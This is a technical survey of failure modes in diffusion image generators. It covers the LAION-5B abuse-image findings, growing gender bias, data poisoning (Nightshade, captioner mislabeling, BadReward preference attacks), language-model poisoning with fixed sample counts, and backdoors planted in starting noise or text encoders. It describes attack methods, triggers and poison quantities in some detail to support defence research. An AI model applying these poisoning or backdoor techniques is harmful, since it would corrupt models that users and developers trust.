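# Security and Safety of Diffusion-Based Image Generation: Failure Modes and Research Priorities

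## How a diffusion image generator works and what counts as a failure

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images by removing noise. Developers train it to clean up pictures they have added noise to. Once trained, it can start from pure noise and produce a new picture. Well-known examples include Stable Diffusion, Flux and Qwen-Image. Research on the security and safety of these generators covers failures such as reproducing a private photograph from the training data, drawing a hand with six fingers, returning a violent image for an ordinary request, or carrying hidden behaviour that someone planted before users downloaded the model. Some of these failures start in the training data and others in the arithmetic of denoising.

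### Adding noise and taking it away

Corrupting an image requires no learning. Write each pixel of a clean image $x_0$ as a number between −1 and 1. Multiply it by a signal weight $a_t$, then add random noise $\varepsilon$, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 and multiplied by a noise weight $b_t$:

$$x_t = a_t\,x_0 + b_t\,\varepsilon, \qquad a_t^2 + b_t^2 = 1$$

The index $t$ counts noise levels. As it rises, the signal weight shrinks and the noise weight grows. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), which first showed that diffusion could produce high-quality images, used 1,000 levels. At the last level, the signal weight is about 0.006, so almost nothing of the picture remains.

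Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5, the signal weight is 0.8 and the noise weight is 0.6. If the noise is −1, the corrupted value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2. If a network correctly predicts the noise as −1, we can subtract the weighted noise and rescale to recover the original pixel, (−0.2 + 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5. If it predicts −0.9 instead, we get 0.425, which is slightly too dark.

The network that makes this prediction is the denoiser. It receives the noisy image and the noise level, and outputs a guess $\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$ at the noise in every pixel. Training minimises the average squared error of that guess:

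$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Each training step picks an image, a noise level and some fresh noise at random, computes the error, and adjusts the network's weights a little to reduce it. The formula for the error, called the loss, is simpler than the one probability theory prescribes, which weights the noise levels unequally. Ho and colleagues dropped this weighting because the pictures came out better without it. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, the FID score (a statistical distance between generated and real images, where lower is better) fell from 13.51 to 3.17. The theoretically correct loss still fit the data slightly better in terms of probability.

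Many different clean images could usually have produced the same noisy one, so the denoiser minimizes squared error by predicting the average of the possible noises, weighted by their probability. At high noise levels, the clean image implied by this prediction is therefore blurry. The same averaging over a finite training set is also relevant to memorization, in which the model stores particular training images closely enough to reproduce them.

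The denoiser's output also gives an estimate of the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of noisy images. The score points in a direction in which a small change would make the image more probable. According to *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022), the predicted noise is approximately the score multiplied by $-b_t$. For the pixel above, a predicted noise of −1 means a score of 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67. The positive score means that brightening the pixel would make the image more probable, which fits, since the noise had darkened it. This is only an estimate, and Ho and Salimans point out that the output of an ordinary neural network need not be the gradient of any density.

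Image generation, which researchers call sampling, starts with random noise. The sampler runs the denoiser, removes a small part of the predicted noise and repeats at a slightly lower noise level. In the method of Ho and colleagues, it also adds a little fresh noise at every step except the last. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this process as refining the image from coarse structure to fine detail.

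The generator removes noise in steps because its early guesses are too unreliable to act on fully. With a signal weight of 0.8 and a noise weight of 0.6, an error of 0.1 in the predicted noise moves the recovered pixel by 0.075. With a signal weight of 0.1, the same error moves it by about 1, which is half the range from black to white.

Running the model repeatedly for each image takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) estimate in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* that generating 50,000 samples from a strong model of the time took about five days on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Later methods either skip steps, which lowers quality somewhat, or train a second network to imitate the slow one in far fewer steps. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the second approach in *LLaDA-Image* to reduce sampling to two to four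 steps.

### Making the image follow the prompt

So far nothing tells the sampler what to draw. The denoiser can take the prompt as an extra input, but developers usually want a stronger effect than that alone produces. They get it from guidance, which runs the denoiser once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and then exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing) + w\,\big(\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing)\big)$$

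Setting $w$ to 0 ignores the prompt, and setting it to 1 gives the ordinary prompted prediction. (The $w$ in Ho and Salimans's formula is one lower.) Suppose that, for the earlier pixel at −0.2, the denoiser predicts noise of −0.8 without the prompt and −1 with it. At $w = 3$ the guided prediction is −0.8 + 3 × (−0.2) = −1.4. The recovered pixel is then 0.8, compared with 0.5 with the prompt alone and 0.35 without it. At $w = 5$ it would be 1.1, which is brighter than any real pixel can be.

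*GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) applied this formula to free-form text. The researchers replaced 20% of the captions with empty text during an additional round of training, so that one network could make predictions both with and without a caption. Human judges preferred the guided samples to those of DALL-E, OpenAI's earlier generator, 87% of the time for photorealism and 69% for matching the caption.

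Stronger guidance reduces the variety of the generated images. In a toy example with three overlapping classes, Ho and Salimans show that it pushes each class away from the others and concentrates most of the class's probability in a smaller region. Guidance also multiplies the change the prompt makes to the prediction, including the effect of any unwanted associations that the training data has tied to the prompt's words.

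### The other parts of a text-to-image model

Most current generators denoise a compressed version of the image rather than its pixels. In latent diffusion, which Rombach and colleagues introduced, an encoder first compresses each training image into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent code. The denoiser learns to remove noise from these codes, and at the end of sampling a decoder turns the finished code into pixels in a single pass. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, describes an encoder that shrinks each side of the image eightfold and keeps 16 numbers per position. A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes a code with a twelfth as many numbers. The compression loses some detail, and the quality of the decoder limits the quality of the final picture, however good the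 denoiser is.

A text encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, roughly one for each word or piece of a word. Developers often reuse an encoder from another project and freeze it, meaning its weights don't change while the image generator is trained. The image generator then inherits any weaknesses in that encoder. Qwen-Image, for example, uses a vision-language model (one that handles both images and text) with 7 billion parameters as its text encoder, attached to a denoiser with 20 billion (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen-Image Technical Report*).

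Cross-attention connects the text to the picture. Inside the denoiser, each position in the image produces a query vector, and each text vector produces a key and a value. The layer compares the query with every key, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. *A-STAR* (2023) illustrates this with a picture of a cat and a bird, in which the weights for "cat" concentrate on the cat and those for "bird" on the bird. Newer designs often let the image vectors alter the text vectors too. Esser and colleagues do this by putting both into one joint attention operation.

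Stable Diffusion 3, Flux and LLaDA-Image use flow matching with straight paths between noise and data. The network learns to predict a velocity, which is the direction and speed at which a noisy image should move along its path. Esser and colleagues show that the loss can be rewritten as noise prediction with different weights on the noise levels, and *ConceptAttention* (2025), which studies Flux and Stable Diffusion 3, calls both diffusion models.

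### One photograph's path through the pipeline

When someone posts a photograph of their dog on a public website, a developer's software may collect it along with the surrounding text. The Qwen Team gathered and annotated billions of such image-text pairs. Its first filters remove broken files, small images, near-duplicates, and sexual, violent or otherwise offensive content. Chen and colleagues used about 220 million training samples, 98% of them real images, and kept only those above set thresholds for size, aesthetics and technical quality. These checks do not determine who posted an image or why.

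The next step is captioning. The owner may have written only "Rex, summer 2019", which gives a model little information about dogs or beaches, so a vision-language model generates a fuller description. When Esser and colleagues trained on an even mix of original and machine-written captions, their model's score on GenEval rose from 43.3% to 49.8%. GenEval tests whether images contain the objects, colours and positions specified in the prompt. They kept original captions in the mix because the captioning model cannot identify every concept. The Qwen Team likewise kept some website captions to preserve the names of plants and cartoon characters. Keeping original captions can also leave a person's name attached to a photograph.

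During pre-training, the denoiser trains on the photograph at low resolution, often 256 by 256 pixels, along with millions of others. Captions may not matter at this stage. Chen and colleagues first taught their model what images look like and then how words relate to them, so more than 90% of their training samples had no captions. Fine-tuning then uses higher resolutions and more carefully chosen pictures. Some developers add preference tuning, which uses comparisons between images to make the model more likely to produce the favoured kind.

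After a developer publishes a model, hobbyists and companies fine-tune it further with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. A correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights would normally need about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA builds it by multiplying two thin tables, for example 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together hold about 131,000. The resulting file is small enough to share easily and can add a style, a subject or a skill to the base model, but anyone who loads it is trusting whoever made it.

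The developer then decides what to release. Nichol and colleagues kept their 3.5-billion-parameter model private, citing disinformation and deepfakes, and published a smaller one trained on filtered data. Chen and colleagues published their full model along with the training code and detailed recipes. A company can also host a model on its own servers and let customers send prompts.

When a customer of a hosted service types a prompt, the text encoder converts it, the sampler runs and the decoder produces a picture. A filter may check the prompt first, and another may check the picture before the customer receives it. The dog photograph is normally no longer present at this stage. Unless the model has memorized it, its influence survives only as tiny changes to billions of weights.

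Here, the model means the denoiser, the text encoder and the decoder. The system is everything an operator builds around them, including filters, user accounts, usage limits and request logs. If a model draws an explicit picture for a child's homework prompt and a filter blocks it, the model has failed but the system has worked. A filter that blocks an ordinary anatomical diagram is a system failure. Two companies can run identical weights and offer products with very different risks, so a safety test of one product is weak evidence about the other unless the tester reports which filters were on.

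### What counts as a failure

A failure mode is a repeatable way in which the model or the system around it does something its makers or users did not intend, with or without an attacker. Because sampling starts from random noise, "repeatable" means that the fault recurs at a measurable rate, even a low one, though a fault that appears once in a million images is hard to study. If a prompt yields a near-copy of a training photograph once in every thousand attempts, that is a failure mode, and a service with enough users will run into it regularly.

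The definition says "makers or users" because the two can want different things. A person who gets a forbidden picture past a filter has received what they intended, but the picture is still a failure because the maker meant to block it. Someone who uses a photorealistic generator to illustrate a false news story may be using it as its makers designed it. That is misuse, but it is a failure mode only if the makers meant to prevent it.

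Security deals with failures that an adversary causes, while safety covers harm that can occur without one. Not everyone uses the terms this way. *Responsible Diffusion*, a survey of the field (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), divides the threats into privacy, robustness, safety, fairness, copyright and truthfulness, and places deliberate attacks such as hidden backdoors under "safety". The distinction is still useful because the presence of an adversary changes how to measure a defence. The failure rate on ordinary prompts is informative when nobody is attacking. It is less informative against an attacker, who searches for the rare prompt that works and keeps searching after the developer has fixed the last one.

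Safety and security failures can be hard to tell apart because both can produce the same image. When an innocent prompt yields a harmful image, often no adversary is involved. The training data contained an ugly association and guidance amplified it, which is a safety failure. But the same image could appear because someone planted altered pictures on the web a year earlier, or because the user installed a LoRA file with a backdoor and the prompt happened to contain its trigger. Those are security failures, even if the attacker is no longer active.

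Whether a fault is a safety failure or a security failure depends on how it came about. An operator who receives a complaint can't determine this from the image alone or from the user's good faith, and may have to treat the fault as both until someone has traced the cause. The repairs also differ. Better-balanced data might correct an accidental association, but it would do nothing about a malicious file that users keep downloading.

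### What an attacker knows and can change

Claims about security mean little without a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can change. One attacker might have a copy of the dog photograph and want to find out whether it was in the training set, but only be able to send prompts. Another might want to change what the model produces for the word "dog", know nothing about its internals, and be able to post pictures where a developer is likely to collect them. A defence against one of these attackers may be useless against the other.

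For knowledge of the model, Wei and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

- With black-box access, an attacker sees only the finished images and has no view of the weights, the architecture or the settings.
- With grey-box access, the attacker also obtains the intermediate outputs of the denoiser at each sampling step, but still not the weights. This level suits diffusion particularly well, because a generator that works in steps has many intermediate results to expose.
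- With white-box access, the attacker has the weights, the architecture and the code, and can follow every internal computation.

These levels describe what the attacker can see, not whether they can alter the training data or weights. The person posting doctored dog pictures can alter the training data without even black-box access to the model.

Wei and colleagues call the black-box setting "the most difficult and realistic scenario". That is fair for a hosted service whose operator guards the weights. But anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, so every user has white-box access by default, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge in the same survey. An attacker can compute exactly how a small change to an input affects the output, run as many trials as their hardware allows without an operator watching, and retrain the model for their own purposes.

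Open models are also no longer minor alternatives to closed ones. At its release in September 2026, LLaDA-Image had the highest scores among open-source models on Qwen-Image-Bench, a test of image generation, and its makers published what others need to continue training it. Further training of this 6-billion-parameter model still takes powerful hardware. But *MiniDog* (2026) describes pre-training and fine-tuning a 22-million-parameter generator on 26,000 pictures of dogs, using four consumer graphics cards, so a determined amateur can practice the whole process.

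Openness also creates a supply chain that attackers can tamper with. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, give two reasons why diffusion models are especially exposed: developers train them on data from many open sources, and people share trained models widely on public platforms such as Hugging Face, where an attacker can offer a manipulated copy. Filters offer limited protection because they are usually separate from the model's weights, so whoever runs a downloaded model decides whether to use them. A developer who later discovers a flaw cannot recall the copies already in circulation. The same access lets independent researchers inspect an open model for hidden behaviour or copied images without asking its developer's permission.

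## Bad and poisoned training data

A developer who gathers billions of pictures from the web cannot look at them all. The collection may include illegal or private pictures. It may also be skewed even if no single picture is objectionable; for example, almost every chef in it may be a man. Or an adversary may have added or altered pictures to change what the model learns, which researchers call poisoning.

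Illegal images, skew and poisoning are detected in different ways. An illegal photograph may have no visible effect on the outputs, so investigators find it by comparing the training images with lists of known illegal files. Skew appears only across many outputs, so measuring it requires generating images in bulk and counting what they show. Poisoning may affect only one word, so a model that draws "dog" wrongly can still pass a test that uses other prompts. To find it, a developer has to test the right word or look for signs of tampering in the training images.

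### Illegal images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of more than 5.85 billion links to web images, with captions, which the German non-profit LAION compiled from a public web crawl. The list contains no images itself (LAION, 2023), so developers download them from the links. The makers of Stable Diffusion trained several versions on images from parts of the list. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel was chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse.

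The researchers could not lawfully search for such images directly, so they needed a method that didn't require anyone at Stanford to view them. Thiel described the steps in an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023). The team started with links that LAION's own software had rated as most likely to be explicit. They submitted these to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares a picture's fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is allowed to examine the material, checked the matches. The team then scanned similar entries, used a classifier to look for abuse images that weren't already known, and compared exact file fingerprints with a database from a US child-protection organisation.

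404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that the search found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. About 30% of the links the team checked were already dead, so earlier models may have been trained on images that nobody can now examine. Thiel guessed that the real number could be two to five times what the team found.

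The effect of these images on the models is less clear. Thiel wrote that they do not necessarily change the output drastically, because a model can combine concepts it has learned from separate, legal pictures. But the illegal images probably have some influence, and repeated copies reinforce the images of particular victims.

LAION withdrew the dataset immediately and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. To clean it, LAION compared the dataset's stored fingerprints with about 16 million from child-protection organisations and others from Thiel, then removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported (LAION, 2024). LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links are probably dead, but this bound covers only files the organisations already knew about. The comparison could also miss a resized copy of a known image because it used exact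 fingerprints, which change completely if a single pixel changes.

Publishing a cleaned list created another difficulty, because anyone could compare it with the old one and use the missing links to find the illegal images. LAION therefore used its explicit-content scores and a keyword filter to remove about 65 million entries in all, so that the comparison no longer singles out the illegal ones. A stricter version removes about 176 million entries, including most sexual content.

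Cleaning the dataset does not change models already trained on it. Thiel recommended withdrawing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures, and estimated that probably thousands of models were derived from it. Runway later removed the original model from Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), but the removal did not affect copies people had already downloaded.

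Some people have proposed going further and removing every picture of a child from training data. A study led by Ana-Maria Cretu, reported in CISPA's *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, found that even this gives only limited protection. This is partly because current detectors miss some of the pictures, and partly because people can fine-tune a filtered model on new ones.

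### Skew that grew while safety improved

Removing explicit images from the training data can make a model safer in one respect but leave it as biased as before. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (Wu, Shen et al., 2024) compares three versions of Stable Diffusion released between October 2022 and July 2023. The developers trained version 1.5 on unfiltered data, filtered some adult content out of the data for version 2.1, and did not disclose how they prepared the data for XL.

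For the safety test, the researchers collected 1,334 prompts that were likely to produce unsafe images and generated ten images per prompt with each version. An automatic checker flagged an average of 20.9% of the images from version 1.5, 14.4% from version 2.1 and 11.3% from XL. But two of the researchers looked at the images and found that only sexual content had declined. On a smaller set of prompts that also covered violent, disturbing, hateful and political images, those four categories were about as bad in every version, possibly because LAION had labelled its data for pornography but not for the other categories.

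To measure gender bias, the researchers generated 50 portraits for each of ten occupations with each version. Their score is the average distance of the male and female shares from one half. If 90% of the portraits show men, the score is 0.4. The score ranges from 0 for an even split to 0.5 when every portrait shows the same gender.

| Version | Average share of images flagged as unsafe | Gender bias across ten occupations |
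|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 20.9% | 0.417 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 14.4% | 0.456 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 11.3% | 0.490 |

Version 1.5 drew cooks as men 55% of the time, and XL did so every time. Real occupations aren't evenly split either, so a score above zero is not necessarily a distortion, but drawing every cook as a man is one. The trend was less steady for prompts describing a person's character or circumstances, such as "emotional person", where the average score fell from 0.391 to 0.357 and then rose to 0.411. Average racial bias changed little, although some stereotypes moved from one group to another. For example, most of the "poor person" portraits showed Black people in version 2.1 and Asian people in XL. The racial figures are less certain, because the two programs that labelled race agreed on only 56% of the images and people had to settle many of the rest.

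The comparison can't show how much of the change came from the data. XL also had a denoiser about three times as large and handled the prompt differently. Guidance, too, reduces variety in any model. Still, a developer who tracked only unsafe content would have seen steady progress across the three versions and missed the growing gender bias.

### Why a large dataset does not protect a single concept

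An attack on what an image model learns about one word needs far fewer poisoned images than an attack on everything the model draws, which may need millions if the model is trained on hundreds of millions of images. During training, the denoiser learns to predict the average noise for images with a given caption, so pictures of bridges and birthday cakes have little effect on what it learns about the word "dachshund".

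Suppose a dataset has 500 million images and one caption in 100,000 mentions dachshunds. That makes 5,000 dachshund images. An attacker who adds 500 poisoned ones increases the size of the dataset by only 0.0001%, but supplies about 9% of the images that teach the model about dachshunds. Real datasets are sparse in this way. LAION-Aesthetic, a subset of LAION's data selected for attractive pictures, has few images for a typical concept, even counting those with related words.

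The simplest poison is a mislabelled picture, such as a cat with the caption "dog". Between 500 and 1,000 of these can corrupt a concept as common as "dog". But a person or a program can spot the mismatch by comparing the pictures with their captions.

Nightshade, a tool for artists who want to deter developers from using their work without permission, avoids this giveaway. As Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) describe in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, the tool takes a real picture of a dog and generates a picture of something unrelated, such as a cat. It then alters the dog picture, within a limit meant to keep the changes hard to see, so that a neural network's internal representation of it moves towards that of the cat. People and ordinary classifiers still recognise a dog, but an image generator that trains on the picture with its accurate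 caption learns to associate the word "dog" with features of cats. Many concepts have so few clean images that poisoning even tens of samples can significantly change what the model learns.

The damage also spreads to related concepts, so poisoning "dog" makes pictures of wolves and puppies worse. This happens because the model represents related words in similar ways, and what it learns about one affects the others. The spread makes the attack more powerful, but it also gives the developer more chances to notice it. If attackers poison many concepts, the whole model can collapse and produce random, incoherent images. *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) analyses this effect mathematically and confirms it in experiments.

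Artists who use Nightshade to protect their work only have to post altered pictures and need no access to the model. The same is true of someone who wants to sabotage a model for malicious reasons.

### Poisoning captions and preferences

When a model writes the training captions, an attacker cannot poison the data by posting a picture of a cat with the caption "dog", because the model will call it a cat. However, the attacker can alter the picture instead. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) showed that small changes to an image can make a captioning model describe it wrongly. This puts a mislabelled pair in the training data without the attacker writing a caption or changing the captioning model.

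The attack succeeded over 73% of the time against commercial captioning services from Google and Microsoft, without access to their internals. Possible defences worked to some extent, but an attacker who knew about them could get around them. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues expect attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other, lowering the quality of training data and making image models more expensive to develop.

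Preference tuning gives an attacker another way in. In one common form, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which of two images people will prefer for a prompt, and the developer then trains the image generator to earn high scores from it. For a prompt $p$, a chosen image $x_w$ and a rejected image $x_l$, the reward model's loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(p, x_w) - r(p, x_l)\big)$$

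Here $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ converts the difference between two scores into a probability. If the chosen image scores one point higher than the rejected one, the reward model assigns a 73% probability to the choice people made. Training widens the gap by giving higher scores to whatever distinguishes the chosen images from the rejected ones, including features that the people comparing them never noticed.

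*The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called BadReward. The attacker contributes pairs of images to a project that collects human preferences. One image in each pair looks ordinary and attractive, but has been altered so that the reward model's image encoder represents it as containing a concept the attacker wants to promote. The other image looks worse. Honest annotators choose the better-looking image, and their votes teach the reward model to favour the hidden concept for prompts that contain a chosen word. The attack also works on methods that train the generator directly on people's choices, with no separate reward model. In tests on Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, success rates reached 96.88%.

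This version of the attack requires the attacker to know which image encoder the developer uses and to contribute to the preference data. The researchers assume that the attacker can do the latter by joining the crowd that supplies the comparisons. They did not test the attack on projects where an AI model does the judging. The number of potential targets is growing as preference tuning becomes more common. Of the 14 image models they surveyed, none had reported using it before May 2025, while every one released since August 2025 with a public technical report had used it.

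Preference tuning can also counteract poisoning. Duan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion 3.5 during fine-tuning so that prompts about a joker produced a well-known politician, then gradually weakened the effect with clean preference tuning. However, they used a range of prompts about jokers for this tuning, and a developer who did not know which word was poisoned might not include it.

### Harmful images from innocent prompts

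A poisoned model can also produce harmful images from harmless prompts. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 so that the prompt "a photo of a cat" produced a hateful meme, such as an antisemitic caricature. Twenty poisoned samples were enough in every case they tried, and five were enough in some.

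These numbers are smaller than Nightshade's partly because the experiment assumes an attacker with full control of the fine-tuning, such as someone who modifies a model and shares it online, or a dishonest contractor hired by a company. The poisoned pictures are therefore not diluted by millions of clean ones. The experiment shows how easy it is to tamper with a finished model, but it is weak evidence of how many pictures someone would have to post on the web to get the same result.

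As with Nightshade, the damage spread to other concepts. A model poisoned on "cat" also produced the caricature for "dog", and to a lesser extent for "truck" and "airplane". Poisoning one concept affected another more when the original model's pictures of the two were more alike. With 20 samples of the caricature, the model's FID score on ordinary captions rose from about 40 to 92, a drop in quality that a routine test would catch. But the researchers also found a way to limit the spread, which lowered the score to about 49 while the targeted prompt still produced the caricature. A normal score therefore doesn't prove that a model is clean.

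### Does poisoning get harder with scale?

If poisoning requires a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, the attack gets harder as datasets grow because the attacker must supply more poisoned examples. If a fixed number of examples is enough, a larger dataset does not make the attack harder and may even offer more places to insert them.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. They trained 72 models in total, three for each configuration.

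With 250 documents, every size of model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and ordinary text otherwise, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest model, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. The same pattern held for an attack that taught a model to switch from English to German, and for poisoned fine-tuning data that made a model comply with harmful requests. More training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching attack.

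This is strong evidence that scale alone does not protect language models, at least up to 13 billion parameters and for fairly simple behaviours. Nobody has shown the same for image models. The image experiments above show that small numbers of poisoned images can work against particular models, many of them during fine-tuning. To test whether the language-model result holds for image generators, researchers would have to train generators of several sizes from scratch, increasing the clean data with model size while keeping the number of poisoned images fixed.

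Dataset size may also matter more for some attacks than for others. The trigger in the language experiments was a phrase that clean text would rarely if ever contain, so adding clean text did little to counteract the poison. A rare trigger in image captions might behave the same way. The word "dog" is different because a larger web dataset usually contains more genuine dog images, which counteract the poisoned ones. The number of poisoned images needed to corrupt a common word may therefore grow with the dataset, while the number needed for an obscure artist's name or an invented word may hardly change.

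### What the defences miss

Deduplication removes repeated and nearly identical images, which stops an attacker from gaining influence by posting the same picture hundreds of times. It also makes a model less likely to copy its training images. It does little against Nightshade, whose users can start from a different photograph each time.

Content filters look for forbidden content, so they can miss poisoned images that look harmless, such as an ordinary picture of a dog. They can also miss harmful images whose meaning depends on context. Wu, Yu and colleagues point out that Stable Diffusion's built-in checker passes a notorious hateful meme as safe, and that a classifier with over 90% accuracy on unsafe images in general correctly classifies only 44% of hateful memes.

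Other filters detect signs of tampering. LightShed reconstructs the changes that tools such as Nightshade make to a picture and subtracts them. It works because those changes are more regular than the pictures themselves. Martin and colleagues confirmed this in their own analysis and also found that applying two protection tools one after the other made the changes easier to detect. However, an attacker could respond with less regular changes, and a developer who uses such a filter to clean scraped art also removes a protection that the artist added.

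Caption checks compare each picture with its text and discard pairs that do not match. LAION applied one when it compiled LAION-5B. Such checks can catch crude mislabelling but are much weaker against Nightshade, which uses accurate captions. They could also fail against an attack on the captioning model if the checking network misreads the altered picture in the same way. Checking with a different network would help, unless the attacker has prepared for both.

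Provenance means keeping a record of where each image came from and whether it has changed since. This matters for a dataset made of links, because whoever controls a website can replace an image after the dataset's curators have approved it. In 2023 LAION computed a fingerprint of every image in LAION-5B to detect such replacements, and later used the fingerprints to find the illegal images without opening them. But a fingerprint can't reveal whether an image was already poisoned when LAION recorded it. Knowing that an image came from a trustworthy source doesn't rule out poisoning either, since artists' own websites are likely places to find images altered with Nightshade.

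Outsiders can check such records only if the developer publishes them. Thiel could search LAION-5B because LAION had released it. He suspects that other generators have similar problems to varying degrees. When Fortune (2023) covered the Stanford findings, OpenAI said it did not use LAION's data. That rules out one source of contamination, but outsiders still do not know what the company's own dataset contains.

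## Backdoors in shared models and add-ons

Someone who shares a model, or modifies it before passing it on, may have added a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. According to *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022), a successfully backdoored model performs about as well as a clean one when the trigger is absent and reliably produces what the attacker chose when it is present. Performance without the trigger matters because a careful user tests a downloaded model, for example by measuring its FID score, and rejects it if the pictures are worse than advertised.

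Poisoning changes a model through its training data, while a backdoor is a hidden behavior that a trigger activates, and either can occur without the other. Nightshade poisons training data but uses no trigger. If it targets dogs, for example, everyone who asks for a dog gets the damaged result. EvilEdit plants a backdoor without poisoned data by editing the model's weights directly. Some researchers use the terms differently. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) treats backdoors as a special case of targeted poisoning, and *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) counts Nightshade as a backdoor.

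### Backdoors in the starting noise

An ordinary generator starts from noise that averages zero. In BadDiffusion, the attack that Chou and colleagues devised, the trigger is a pattern added to this noise, such as a grey box or a pair of glasses. The attacker trains the model normally on most images but corrupts a small share of them differently. If $y$ is the target image and $r$ is an image that contains the trigger, the corrupted version is

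$$x'_t = a_t\,y + (1 - a_t)\,r + b_t\,\varepsilon$$

As the signal weight $a_t$ falls, the target fades and the trigger image replaces it. If a pixel is 0.5 in the target and 1 in the trigger image, then at a signal weight of 0.8 the corrupted pixel averages 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, compared with 0.4 in normal training. At the last noise level, it averages nearly 1 instead of nearly 0.

A single shifted pixel is hard to tell from ordinary noise, which often reaches 1. But the average of 100 ordinary noise values is typically only about 0.1 away from zero, so a patch of 100 pixels that averages 1 stands out. The denoiser normally has to average over many possible clean images, but in training the target was the only clean image paired with noise shifted this way, so the denoiser predicts the target. Each step then removes some of the trigger along with the noise and brings the image closer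 to the target. The attacker doesn't need to alter the sampler.

Chou and colleagues found that poisoning 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images was enough to implant a backdoor in most of the settings they tried. Fine-tuning a clean model worked better than training one from scratch and sometimes took only ten passes through the data. In a larger model trained on celebrity faces, adding an image of a pair of glasses to the input noise made the model produce a picture of a cat. Even with half the training images poisoned, that model's FID score on ordinary noise was 10% better than the clean model's, so a user comparing their image quality would have preferred the backdoored model.

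In practice, the attacker needs some control over the input, because software normally draws the starting noise at random and random noise will almost never contain the trigger. Image repair, where the user supplies the damaged picture, can provide that control. Chou and colleagues found that a trigger in such a picture also produced the target.

Other noise backdoors follow the same pattern. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) expresses them all as a mixture of target, trigger and noise, with different weights for each attack. Truong and colleagues explain that TrojDiff, for example, can use a whole picture as the trigger and gives it a separate schedule. BadDiffusion instead reuses the noise schedule.

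These weights affect whether a backdoor still works when the user changes the sampler. BadDiffusion often fails in that case, so the same researchers developed *VillanDiffusion* (2023), which covers many samplers and also text-to-image models. With a fast sampler called UniPC and 20% of the data poisoned, the average squared error between the output and the target was 0.235 for BadDiffusion and 0.0001, a near-perfect copy, for VillanDiffusion. In an independent test with the same sampler, *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured a higher error of 0.14 for VillanDiffusion. That test poisoned only 10% of the data, which may explain part of the gap.

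### Backdoors in the text encoder and attention layers

In a text-to-image model, the trigger can be part of the prompt, which is easier for an attacker to influence than the noise. The denoiser receives the prompt only as vectors from the text encoder, so if the encoder turns a prompt about a boat on a lake into the vectors for a portrait of Rick Astley, an unmodified denoiser will generate that portrait.

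Struppek and colleagues used this example to demonstrate their attack on Stable Diffusion. They fine-tuned a copy of the encoder to match the original on ordinary prompts and to return the target's vectors when the prompt contained the trigger. The fine-tuning required text but no images, and adding one backdoor took about 100 seconds on a single graphics processor. The trigger was a Cyrillic letter that looks identical to a Latin one, though an emoji or an ordinary word would also work. They also built a subtler version that keeps the prompt's subject and changes only an attribute, such as the style. One encoder could hold 32 backdoors with only a slight loss of accuracy on a standard image-recognition test.

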